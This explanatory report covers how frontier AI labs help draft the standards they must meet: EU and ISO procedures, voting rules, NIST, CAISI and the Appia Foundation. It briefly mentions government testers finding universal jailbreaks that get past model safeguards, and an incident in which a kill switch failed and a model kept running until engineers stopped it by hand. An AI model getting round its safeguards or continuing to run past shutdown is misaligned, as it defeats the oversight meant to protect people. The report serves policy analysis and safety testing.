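# How frontier AI labs take part in writing the standards they must later meet

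## How a technical standard is written, approved and made binding

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out requirements or methods, so that someone can check a product or an organisation against them. Standards cover screw threads, bicycle helmets and, more recently, how companies build and manage artificial intelligence. According to *Small Yards, Big Tents* (Kerry, 2024), a Brookings Institution report, industry and other experts usually do most of the writing and adopt the text by voluntary consensus, and it is not binding until a government takes it into law or regulation.

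Staff at frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), help draft technical standards that the labs may later have to meet. Manufacturers in other industries have long done the same. People disagree about whether this is a sensible use of expertise or a way for companies to write their own rules. Much of the disagreement is about who may propose a text, who drafts it, who votes on it, and what legal weight it acquires.

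The main international standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which run a joint subcommittee on AI. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, run a joint committee called JTC 21, which writes the standards that support the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. CEN-CENELEC says the committee has over 300 experts from more than 20 countries, in five working groups. Companies cannot be members of any of these four organisations, because the members are national bodies, such as DIN in Germany or BSI in Britain. An engineer who wants to work in JTC 21 normally goes through one of these national bodies. Some other organisations are more open to companies. At ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, industry takes part directly, as Small Business Standards' *How are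 standards drafted* explains.

### One standard, from proposal to revision

EN 18286 is a useful example because it has been through every stage except revision. It sets requirements for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first published standard in support of the AI Act. It is aimed mainly at providers of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes uses in recruitment, education and law enforcement. It becomes relevant to a frontier lab when the lab offers such a system, not merely when it trains a large general-purpose model.

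ISO and IEC published a management-system standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. In May 2024, the Commission's AI Office indicated that this standard did not fully fit the final AI Act, according to Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, so JTC 21 developed a separate one.

Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), national members, technical committees, the European Commission, international organisations, and European trade, professional or scientific associations may propose new work. A single company has to persuade one of these to make the proposal for it. At least five national members must then commit to taking part. ISO/IEC's *Directives, Part 1* (2026) sets out a similar procedure for worldwide standards. A national body or a not-for-profit membership association with the right kind of liaison status may propose a standard. Two-thirds of the participating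 national bodies that vote must approve the proposal, and four or five of them, depending on the size of the committee, must nominate experts.

Under the ISO/IEC procedure, whoever makes a proposal nominates the project leader and should make every effort to supply a first working draft. A company employee who persuades a national body to sponsor a proposal can therefore supply the text that everyone else will spend the next two years amending.

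A working group drafts the standard. For EN 18286 this was JTC 21's group on operational aspects, according to the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*. National bodies appoint the experts, but in both the European and the worldwide system those experts serve "in a personal capacity", so a lab's engineer formally speaks for neither a country nor the lab. In practice, an employee can do the most at this stage, by suggesting definitions, writing clauses, explaining what is technically feasible and arguing that a test is too costly. The employee can also become project leader or convenor, the person who chairs the group, though ISO/IEC oblige both to set aside any national position. In the procedure that ITS Standards' *How we work* describes for European transport standards, the convenor decides whether the group has reached consensus before a draft goes up to the committee.

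The European Commission also takes part in writing AI standards, alongside companies. Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux*, which draws on documents, public events and ten interviews, reports that the EU has, by its own admission, intervened in exceptional ways, taking an active part in working-group discussions, above all on fundamental rights. Outsiders can see little of this because, under the CEN-CENELEC rules, working documents should stay within the bodies that cooperate in the work. A reader of the finished standard therefore cannot normally trace a clause to the person who proposed it. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

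The draft then moves from the working group to the full committee, where countries rather than individuals take positions. ISO and IEC circulate a committee draft for at least eight weeks, and the committee must respond to every comment. In Europe, each national member sends at most three delegates to a committee meeting, who must present a national view that takes account of all affected interests. At this stage the company employee works in the national "mirror" committee that prepares that view. DIN (2026) lists a working committee on foundational standards and conformity as the German committee for EN 18286. The same person can sit in both the European group that drafts a clause and the national group that comments on it.

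The draft then goes to public enquiry, when people outside the process first see the text. CEN sent the draft to its members on 30 October 2025. The enquiry normally lasts twelve weeks and combines public comment with a vote by the national members. A company, a trade union or a private citizen can comment through the national body, and the committee must decide what to do with each comment.

The German dates are odd because DIN lists its edition of the draft as published on 20 February 2026, with comments open until 20 April, although twelve weeks from the end of October ended in January. The final vote closed on 11 June, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Such votes last eight weeks, so it should have opened in mid-April. If these catalogue dates are right, anyone who commented through DIN near the deadline was commenting on a draft that had already gone to a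 vote.

According to CENELEC's *Formal Vote*, the convenor finalises the draft between enquiry and ballot, with an editing committee if there is one, and the full committee approves it. National members then vote yes or no, or abstain. Companies have no vote, but their employees can help decide a national member's vote because national bodies consult at home first. ISO describes comments from national stakeholders as the basis of a member's vote on an enquiry draft. National groups also have their own voting rules. The US group that AAMI, a medical-device association, administers for ISO work settles some matters by a majority of its members and others by two-thirds of those voting.

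After the ballot, the technical content cannot change, except for limited corrections that CEN-CENELEC's technical board may approve in exceptional cases to prevent a deficient standard. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system* (2026) dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July 2026, and the standard was published the same month. Every national member bound by the vote must then adopt the text as a national standard, normally within six months, and withdraw any conflicting national standards. EVS's *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026) shows that Estonia's version was out by 21 August. The committee must review the standard within five years, and may confirm, revise or withdraw it. A company that lost an argument during the drafting has its next chance to change the text at that review.

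### Consensus, and how the votes are counted

A committee is supposed to reach consensus before any ballot. ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement with no "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", reached through a process that tries to take all views into account. Consensus need not mean unanimity. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* uses the same definition.

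Under the ISO/IEC rules, the committee's leadership applies this definition case by case, deciding which interests are "concerned", whether an objection comes from an important part of them, and whether consensus exists. A chair who regards the large developers as the interest most concerned will judge the same objection differently from one who does not. If the opposition counts as sustained, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it but need not succeed, and under the rules such opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". Neither a lab nor a consumer group can therefore stop a draft simply by refusing to agree, though an objector can appeal. Where doubt about consensus remains, ISO/IEC may accept a two-thirds vote of the participating members to move a revised draft to enquiry, and the European committees may decide by majority.

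The ballots themselves leave less to judgement.

| Body | Approval threshold | Enquiry | Final vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | Two-thirds of votes cast by participating members in favour, and no more than one-quarter of all votes cast negative | 12 weeks | 6 weeks |
| CEN | 55% of votes in favour, from countries with at least 65% of the population of all those voting | 12 weeks | 8 weeks |
| CENELEC | A simple majority of votes, and at least 71% of weighted votes | 12 weeks | 8 weeks |

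Abstentions do not count in any of them, and ISO/IEC also discard negative votes submitted without technical comments. The ISO/IEC rule has two parts because all national bodies may vote on a draft, including those that took no part in the committee. The quarter rule is often the stricter part. If thirty participating members vote and nobody else does, twenty votes in favour meet the two-thirds requirement, but the ten against are a third of the total, which exceeds the quarter limit, and the draft fails. Eight negative votes would be enough to block it. A company that wants to stop an international standard at the ballot therefore has to win over several national committees, each with its own membership.

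When the Commission has requested a standard, as it has for the AI Act, CEN and CENELEC count the votes of all members and, separately, those of the national bodies from the European Economic Area (EEA). CEN's *Voting policy* traces the separate count to a 2022 EU regulation, and CEN-CENELEC (2023) applied it to new decisions from July 2023. If the full membership rejects a text but the EEA members approve it, the text passes. If the full membership approves a text but the EEA members reject it, the technical board discusses the matter, and if there is no consensus, the EEA members decide.

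When a draft cannot win approval as a standard, standards bodies can publish a weaker document instead. CEN-CENELEC, for example, can issue a technical specification, which needs a vote but leaves conflicting national standards in place. Delay alone can also end a project, because ISO/IEC cancel any project that has not reached its final ballot after 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year.

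### Documents that resemble standards

In AI safety, people use "standard" for several kinds of text, which differ in who must agree to any change.

A formal standard must go through the procedure just described. A consortium specification needs only the agreement of the consortium's members, such as companies, under rules they set themselves. CEN-CENELEC publish something similar called a workshop agreement, which is agreed between named people and organisations who are responsible for its contents. It can be quick to produce and technically excellent, but no country has voted on it. A code of practice sets out commitments that companies may sign. The EU's code of July 2025 gives providers of general-purpose AI models a way to show that they meet the AI Act, so it matters more directly to frontier labs than EN 18286 does, although no standards body ratified it.

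A benchmark is a set of tasks with a method of scoring, and somebody else has to decide what score is good enough. A standard can use a benchmark as its test method, which makes the choice of tasks part of the rule. A company's own safety framework is a policy describing the dangers the lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Outsiders can hold the lab to this policy, but the lab can rewrite it without anyone's approval.

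Among formal standards, management-system standards prescribe the processes an organisation must have, while performance standards prescribe a result. EN 18286 is a management-system standard. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) ties it to Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system. Smith notes that "quality" in the draft means compliance with the Act's obligations. An auditor using a management-system standard looks for a testing procedure, a person responsible for it, and records that someone followed it. A company with perfect records could still fail a performance standard for the same product, which might require, to take an invented example, that a recruitment tool's error rates for two groups of applicants differ by no more than a stated margin on a stated test.

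Few people would claim to know the right margins for frontier models yet, which makes process requirements attractive to regulators and labs alike. These requirements can also be defended on safety grounds. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, in an essay written while the AI Act was still a proposal, favour several layers of standards, including duties on the organisation to look for safety problems in good faith. Otherwise, a developer could tick off a list of system requirements and infer that its system was safe. But under a pure process standard, a company can be certified for testing carefully even if the standard doesn't specify how dangerous a result has to be before the company must act on it.

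### From voluntary text to obligation

EN 18286 remains voluntary, but it has legal force through the presumption of conformity in EU product law. The Commission requests a standard, the European standards bodies write and approve it, and the Commission then cites it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, anyone who meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The Commission announced the citation of EN 18286 on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

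A provider that follows the standard does not have to make its own case that its quality management satisfies the Act, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. A provider may comply in another way, but it then has to make that case itself. Most will probably prefer the standard, making an optional document the normal way to comply. The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements the standard covers, and JTC 21 is writing separate standards on matters such as datasets, bias and cybersecurity. Where harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission can adopt its own technical requirements, known as common specifications. The high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 and August 2028. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) explains that legislators postponed them partly because the full set of standards was not ready.

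In the United States, the standard is more often written before the law. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a rough sequence in which safety specialists in industry converge on good practices, a private standards body turns some of them into a standard, and a legislature or agency that later regulates the field incorporates the standard by reference, meaning that the law points to the document instead of repeating it. Federal policy favors using such private standards over standards that the government writes for itself. This sequence gives more influence to those who take part at the beginning, possibly years before any legislator is interested. The World Trade Organization also encourages countries to adopt international standards so that national differences do not become trade barriers.

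A standard can also bind a company without legislation. A government department or a bank can refuse to buy from suppliers that do not meet it. A contract can include a promise to conform, which makes departing from the standard a breach. An insurer can ask for a certificate before it offers cover, or charge more without one. These obligations depend on the buyer or insurer having enough bargaining power to insist, and a frontier lab's customers may or may not have it.

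Courts can also give a standard legal weight. In a negligence case, the court asks what a reasonably careful company would have done, and a published standard is convenient but not conclusive evidence of that. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radio receivers, although carrying them was not yet general custom in the trade. A lab could similarly be held liable even if it met a lax industry standard. Regulators can use standards as evidence too. O'Keefe and colleagues observe that the US Federal Trade Commission has repeatedly implied that following independent standards may help to show compliance with the laws it enforces.

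### Who writes, who checks and who pays

Checking whether a company meets a standard is called conformity assessment. In a first-party assessment, the company checks itself and declares the result. In a second-party assessment, a customer checks its supplier. In a third-party assessment, the check is done by an organisation that neither made the product nor buys it. EU law uses designated "notified bodies" for third-party assessments.

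In some branches of EU product law, a manufacturer that has applied harmonised standards may use internal control, a form of first-party assessment. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports the Commission's view that choosing this route does not take a product out of the high-risk category. Where internal control is allowed, a company can still lawfully send an expert to the working group that writes a standard, apply that standard, and then certify its own compliance.

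People who call a standard "independent" may mean that the regulated companies did not write it, that someone else checks compliance, or that someone other than those companies funded the writing or the checking. None of these guarantees the others. An auditor with no ties to a lab may accurately report a pass on a test that the lab's own engineers designed, and adding more outside auditors would not solve that problem. Academics may write a demanding standard that the lab then applies to itself, which excluding lab staff from the drafting would not prevent.

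Money is the hardest of the three to see. Experts must serve in a personal capacity, but that rule doesn't settle who pays their salary while they attend. ISO/IEC count experts' time and travel as part of the total cost of a standard, along with the cost of central offices, which are funded mainly by national bodies' dues. A large company can cover time and travel for several employees over several years, but a charity often cannot, which is why Kerry wants foundations to fund civil-society participation. Standards bodies also depend on membership fees and on selling or licensing the finished texts. Even the German draft of EN 18286 that was open for public comment cost at least €149.80. The company being assessed commonly pays the auditor's fee, and even an auditor with no other connection to a lab may want the lab's business next year.

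## Which standards bodies the frontier labs belong to, and what they do there

A frontier lab can found a standards body, fund it, sit on its steering committee, draft text, vote, or comment on others' drafts. The public record covers founding and membership fairly well but hardly covers drafting. Much of the record on OpenAI comes from its own *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. Most of the rest comes from membership lists and launch announcements.

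In the table, "own account" means the company is the only source for the claim, and "not checked" means the company may or may not take part.

| Body | What it works on | OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | International AI standards | Participates (own account) | Google cites past work with ISO (own account); others not checked |
| JTC 21 | European standards for the AI Act | Not checked | Not checked |
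| NIST AI Consortium | Methods for measuring and evaluating AI | Member | Google, Microsoft and Meta are members; Anthropic was one in 2024, present status not checked; xAI not checked |
| Frontier Model Forum | Safety practices for frontier models | Co-founder (own account) | Not checked |
| Appia Foundation | Criteria for assessing conformity | Founding member | Google and Microsoft are founding members; Anthropic, Meta and xAI are not |
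| Agentic AI Foundation | Protocols and tools for AI agents | Co-founder (own account) | An Anthropic employee helps maintain one protocol; others not checked |
| Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) | Records of where images, video and audio come from | Steering committee (own account) | Not checked |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Security of AI systems | Participates (own account) | Not checked |
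| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | Internet protocols | Takes part in its processes (own account) | Not checked |

OpenAI claims a decision-making seat in only one of these bodies, C2PA. It says it helped found three others. For the rest it uses words such as "participate" and "engage", which could mean anything from reading minutes to drafting text. It names no employees, documents or votes, and gives no funding figures.

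OpenAI says it participates in SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, but doesn't say which national body or liaison association its staff work through, or whether any of them has drafted anything. There is even less evidence of what Google does there. At Appia's launch, one of its vice-presidents mentioned the company's "history with groups like ISO and NIST", according to the announcement by the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects. On JTC 21, the affiliations of the individual experts matter more than any company's list of memberships.

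OpenAI is more forthcoming about its goal, which it says is to turn lessons from building frontier models into practices that governments, other companies and independent assessors can use. For example, its playbook for third-party evaluations lists what an assessment should disclose: the system tested, the tools it could use and the software around it, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available, and the checks on the results. These requests are sensible, because a weak attempt to draw out a dangerous ability can make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI says it has applied the principles in testing with CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for AI testing, and with the UK's AI Security Institute. It describes this work as a foundation for practices that can later be standardised.

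A lab that does this has a text ready when a committee needs a first draft. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that build frontier models, could have a similar effect. Its documents are closer to consortium specifications than to formal standards, but practices its members agree on could start the American sequence that O'Keefe and colleagues describe.

### Protocols that connect products

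Several of the bodies in the table mainly write documents that let different companies' products work together. If an AI agent departs from a shared protocol for requesting files from a database, the request fails, but this doesn't mean the agent is unsafe. Safety and conformity criteria determine whether a product passes, so labs have a more direct interest in how strict those criteria are.

The Agentic AI Foundation is a protocol body that the Linux Foundation set up in December 2025 to make agents from different companies work together. It is separate from Appia, which the Linux Foundation also hosts, according to the French technology site Clubic. Its first projects were the Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which agents connect to outside tools and data, an open-source agent called goose, and AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents. An Anthropic employee is among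 MCP's core maintainers. According to the foundation, its eight founding "platinum" members each have one seat on a technical committee that sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals. By February 2026 the foundation had 146 members and a board chair from Amazon's cloud business (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Most members are in the gold and silver tiers, which do not carry a seat on the technical committee.

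OpenAI also says its work at the IETF and the FIDO Alliance is about interoperability. The FIDO Alliance writes standards for signing in without passwords. People take part in the IETF as individuals, so a company's influence there depends on the engineers it sends and how much time they have.

The division between the two kinds of work is useful, but they overlap. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, joined both Appia and the Agentic AI Foundation in July (OPAQUE, 2026). It plans to give the foundation specifications for establishing an agent's identity, enforcing policies while the agent runs, and producing evidence that the agent obeyed them. An auditor could use that evidence. If a protocol doesn't provide for recording what an agent did, a later safety standard that requires such records will be harder to meet, and developers can cite that difficulty when arguing against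 the standard. Similarly, C2PA's format lets different programs read where a picture came from, and it could also help a provider show that it has met a legal duty to mark AI-generated content.

### The NIST consortium and CAISI

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, runs a consortium in which companies work with universities, non-profits and government bodies on how to measure AI systems. The Biden administration launched it in 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with more than 200 members. VentureBeat listed Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among them.

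NIST renamed and expanded the consortium on 29 May 2026. According to NIST (2026), existing members did not have to reapply but did have to sign an amendment accepting the changes, so an organization that belonged in 2024 may no longer be a member. NIST's member list includes Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. MeriTalk's report on the renaming also mentions Google.

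The labs' main role here is to supply material for research. Members contribute expertise, products, data or models, according to NIST's call for participants, and each signs a cooperative research agreement. Under NIST's guidance to members, that agreement must name everyone who takes part, including anyone who helps informally or briefly. NIST therefore has a record of which lab employees worked on what it produces, which readers of European standards lack for JTC 21.

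The consortium has six task groups on measurement and evaluation, and NIST is restarting an earlier one on chemical and biological security. That group's members share insights into new ways to evaluate AI systems in that field, including whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Task groups don't ratify standards, but a test method that starts in one could end up in a NIST guideline and later in a standard. By then, the choice of what to measure may look like a settled technical matter.

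CAISI has a broader role. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name fits Executive Order 14434, which directed the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" for AI. Military guidance under the order treats the two terms as covering the same technologies, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

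NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's tasks. The centre is to be industry's main contact in the US government for testing commercial systems. It works with the rest of NIST on security guidelines and helps industry develop voluntary standards. It also signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Abroad, it is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and help secure US dominance of international standards.

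CAISI cannot ratify an international standard, and a private body, the American National Standards Institute, holds the US vote in ISO. CAISI influences standards earlier, by publishing methods and helping the people who draft them. Its position is awkward because the same small staff must evaluate American labs and defend American technology against foreign rules. On some questions in an international committee, CAISI may therefore want the same outcome as a US lab it evaluates.

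The US centre for AI safety has a small staff. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In early November it had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in. It had also stopped publishing its research, and Congress had been asking since August why it no longer released reports on the safety of particular systems. NIST has, however, announced a set of key practices from the centre, under its new name, for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of models.

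Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently begun informally supervising the centre's staff. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, but both suggest closer White House involvement with the centre. If they are right, a lab that wants to influence federal testing guidance may have more success talking to the White House than joining a NIST task group.

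OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This is some evidence that labs do not simply want a weak evaluator, but it is not conclusive, because a well-funded centre that works through voluntary agreements might suit a lab better than a regulator with powers to compel.

### The Appia Foundation

Of all these bodies, the Appia Foundation comes closest to writing the tests themselves. The Linux Foundation launched it on 17 June 2026 under its Joint Development Foundation, which provides a legal structure and support staff for groups that write specifications. The thirteen initial members were:

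- Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the chip designer Arm, which supply models, platforms or computing technology;
- Ericsson, Mastercard, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric and Siemens, which use AI in their own industries;
- Nemko and Naaia, which Appia counts among the organisations that test, assess and certify AI systems;
- Armilla AI, which insures AI risks.

Appia's specifications have two parts. Requirements and Guidance states what an organisation has to do, and Assessment Enablement states how to check it. Both build on existing standards from ISO/IEC and other bodies. The Appia Foundation presents its work as a connecting layer that makes existing rules checkable, rather than as another set of rules.

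Turning a requirement into something an assessor can check involves deciding how demanding the requirement is. For example, if a hypothetical standard called for "appropriate testing before release", one criterion might accept a signed report from the developer, while another might have the assessor rerun a sample of the tests. Both would be faithful to the standard, but a lab that passed the first might fail the second. Management-system standards often leave open how much evidence is enough, so much of the real rule-making happens when these criteria are written.

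Appia also wants companies to be able to reuse each other's evidence, which it calls evidence pass-through. Clubic gives the example of a recruitment tool. One company develops the language model, a second adapts it to assess job candidates, a contractor connects it to the employer's personnel system, and the employer's staff configure it. Under Appia's scheme, the model developer would show that the model meets the specifications for the parts it controls. The second company could rely on that evidence and would only have to show that its adaptation meets the specifications for adaptations. The contractor and the employer would do the same for their parts. Nemko Digital (2026), part of one of the founding members, says the specifications will give everyone common names for the parts, so that it is clear which part each piece of evidence covers.

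This would spare thousands of employers from duplicating tests of frontier models that few of them could do properly. It also makes the developer's evidence unusually important. If the criteria for models don't cover a weakness, every company that relies on that evidence inherits the gap, and each can truthfully say that it followed the specifications. Adapting a model can also change how it behaves, so much of the evidence about the original model may not apply to the finished tool. Under Appia's approach, each party remains accountable for its own role and use. For that to work, a company that adapts a model must know which of the developer's results no longer hold after its changes, and the developer may be the only one who can tell it.

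Meeting an Appia specification does not give a company the presumption of conformity that EN 18286 gives. The foundation calls conformity a technical result and lets each legal system decide its legal effect. But Appia has had a workstream on the EU's AI Act from the start, and it expects that some of its specifications may become formal standards through the usual procedures.

Appia's members write its specifications in working groups that any member can join. Drafting is therefore the labs' clearest role there, though no public list shows which clauses OpenAI, Google or Microsoft has worked on. The foundation tells prospective members that joining early is "the chance to influence the criteria while they are still taking form".

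It is less clear who makes the final decisions at Appia. It has three classes of member, steering, general and contributor. Its Steering Committee decides whether the foundation will run its own certification schemes, a question Appia has deliberately left open. The Linux Foundation uses a charter with the same three classes for another Joint Development Foundation project. Under that charter, steering members may sit on the committee and join any working group, general members may join any working group but have no committee seat, and contributors may join only the groups designated for them. The committee must also approve new members. If Appia's charter follows this pattern, a general member can draft as much as a steering member but cannot help decide which newcomers to admit. The launch announcement does not identify the steering members, so it is unclear whether any of the three large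 model developers is among them.

Everyone on the initial list is a company with a commercial interest in the result. The model developers may have to meet the criteria, assessment firms can sell services based on them, and the insurer needs them to price its policies. These interests do not all favour lax criteria, since an insurer that pays for failures and a manufacturer that builds a model into its own equipment both have reason to want demanding tests. Job applicants and borrowers are not represented, although Appia's executive director, Craig Shank, said at the launch that people like them deserve well-assessed systems. The foundation plans an advisory board to bring in academics, governments and civil society, but its published description gives the board no power to amend or block a specification. Clubic implies that, for now, too little attention is being paid to the regulated model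 providers' role in writing the specifications.

Appia has gained members since June, including OPAQUE. Anthropic was not a founder, and there is no known announcement that it has joined since. Its absence does not necessarily mean that it objects to companies writing such criteria, because it is reportedly one of three labs planning their own industry standards authority, SAFA (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

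## The case for having the labs help write the standards

People who want frontier labs to help write standards usually argue that writing a good one requires knowing how developers train and test frontier models and how those models fail. They say much of this knowledge exists only inside the labs, which will share it only if they take part. They also argue that companies adopt a standard more readily when they helped write it, and that a standard written by outsiders alone will be out of date before it is published.

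Mueller and Yoo (2025) make the fullest academic case for this in *Taking Standards Seriously*. They prefer voluntary standards, written in open bodies with many kinds of participant, to conventional regulation. They call this a "second-best" solution and accept that companies may bend standards to their own ends. But they compare voluntary standards with regulation in practice, where large firms also dominate public consultations and lobby legislators.

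In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, proposes to work with developers and others on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, but does not seek to impose requirements. AISI says it is acting now because AI has advanced faster than several of the practices used to manage its risks, and because risks now emerge earlier, while a company is still developing a model.

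### What a drafter has to know

Suppose a standard requires developers to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The drafters must decide which tasks to set, which tools to give the model, how hard the tester should try to draw out the ability, and when in development to run the test. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) reports that developers run such tests in different ways, depending on their resources and on what they expect the model to be able to do. The Forum calls its overview a snapshot because the science is moving so quickly. Someone who has never run such a test could easily write a requirement that sounds strict but fails to detect the dangerous ability.

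Existing standards give this argument some support. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares them with the labs' own safety frameworks. It finds the standards more systematic but often abstract, because their writers had earlier kinds of AI in mind, and it recommends combining the two. Mueller and Yoo add that governments have a poor record of choosing technical specifications. Their best-known example is the Clipper Chip, a US government scheme of the 1990s that would have let law enforcement read encrypted communications. A researcher exposed serious flaws in it, few people used it, and the government dropped it within a few years. This example is better evidence for expert scrutiny than for letting manufacturers help write the standards.

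Technical knowledge also can't settle how much risk is acceptable. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that a benchmark for bias involves a value judgement about how much discrimination to tolerate. A lab's engineers may know better than anyone how often a safeguard fails under attack, but they have no special authority on how often it may fail before the company has to delay a release. Their employer also stands to lose money if the limit is strict. The labs' expertise is therefore a better reason to involve them in designing the tests than in setting the pass mark, although the choice of test partly determines who passes.

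### A case in which access improved the safeguards

The best-documented example of a lab's knowledge improving a safety test comes from AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI reported that both institutes had voluntarily worked with them to test the safeguards on the companies' models. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that the developers provided "deep system access".

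This kind of access matters because a lab may protect a model with several layers of safeguards. An ordinary user who gets a refusal can't tell whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked the answer. A tester who can see the layers can attack them one at a time and tell the lab which one failed.

The institutes and the companies used this work to find and fix vulnerabilities, according to AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. OpenAI says the institutes' work on capability assessments and on safeguards against biological misuse led to "concrete improvements in our systems", though it does not list them.

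AISI has published how long its testers take to find a universal jailbreak, which is a method of getting round a model's safety rules that works for many different requests. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported in December 2025 that this time had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. The labs were presumably also improving their safeguards without help, so the increase does not show how much the collaboration contributed.

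Even so, the case supports the claim that access to a lab's systems makes outside testing more useful. It doesn't show that a lab needs a vote on the standard, because Anthropic and OpenAI gave this access without getting a vote in return.

### How much only the labs know

Mueller and Yoo doubt that governments can ever match the private sector's expertise. They cite salaries of up to $800,000 for new AI PhDs, and point out that a handful of generalists could not cover every use of the technology. Even some opponents of industry-written rules, including the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), accept that frontier labs have deep technical expertise.

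But some of this expertise is outside the labs. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with bringing top technical people into government despite paying less than companies do. AI safety non-profits in several countries use AISI's evaluation tools, and AISI has published a playbook, with open-source code, for building a similar testing platform. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), which Singapore's AI safety institute hosts, refers readers to NIST, METR and academic researchers for guidance on testing AI agents.

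CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* points out that public institutes also have national security information that frontier labs lack. For example, a lab may know that its model can explain a step in making a weapon, but only an intelligence agency knows whether that step is the one holding a particular group back. Former lab employees are another source of information, though their knowledge goes out of date and confidentiality agreements may limit what they can say.

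Most of this outside knowledge is about testing an existing model. Outsiders know much less about how a company trained the model or what went wrong along the way. If AISI is right that risks now emerge during development, this gap is becoming more important. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) describes an incident on 20 September in which an automated kill switch failed and a model kept running for more than two hours, until engineers stopped it by hand. Anyone drafting a standard for emergency shutdown would want to know why the switch failed, and the obvious sources are the company's engineers and logs.

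### Whether the labs need a vote before they will share

The claim that labs will share what they know only if they help write the standard is the weakest part of the argument. In 2023 the British government encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit (*Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, UK government). It did not offer them a vote on anything in return. The following year, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). So companies will disclose a fair amount when a government asks, but some will be slow or won't do it at all.

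AISI also depends on the companies' goodwill, since it has no legal power to make them hand over a model. In September 2026 AISI said Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. That month the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until a US review was complete. By mid-October AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. If those press reports are right, giving the labs a bigger part in British standards would not have prevented the interruption in testing.

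The alternative is to require disclosure by law. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British policy. Ministers also plan to amend a cyber security bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A standards body could then learn from failures such as the broken kill switch whether or not the company wanted to help. Gentler options are for a lab to second an engineer to a regulator for a year, or for drafters to call the engineer to testify and answer questions.

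Defenders of participation can reply that compulsory disclosure reveals only what somebody thought to ask for. A company that must hand over documents may have its lawyers review them first and disclose as little as it can. An engineer working with the drafters can point out that a proposed test would give the same result for a safe model and a dangerous one. Mueller and Yoo value this kind of continuous feedback on what works in practice, as opposed to what sounds good in theory. It is a good reason to include engineers in the drafting, though they could give the same feedback without a vote.

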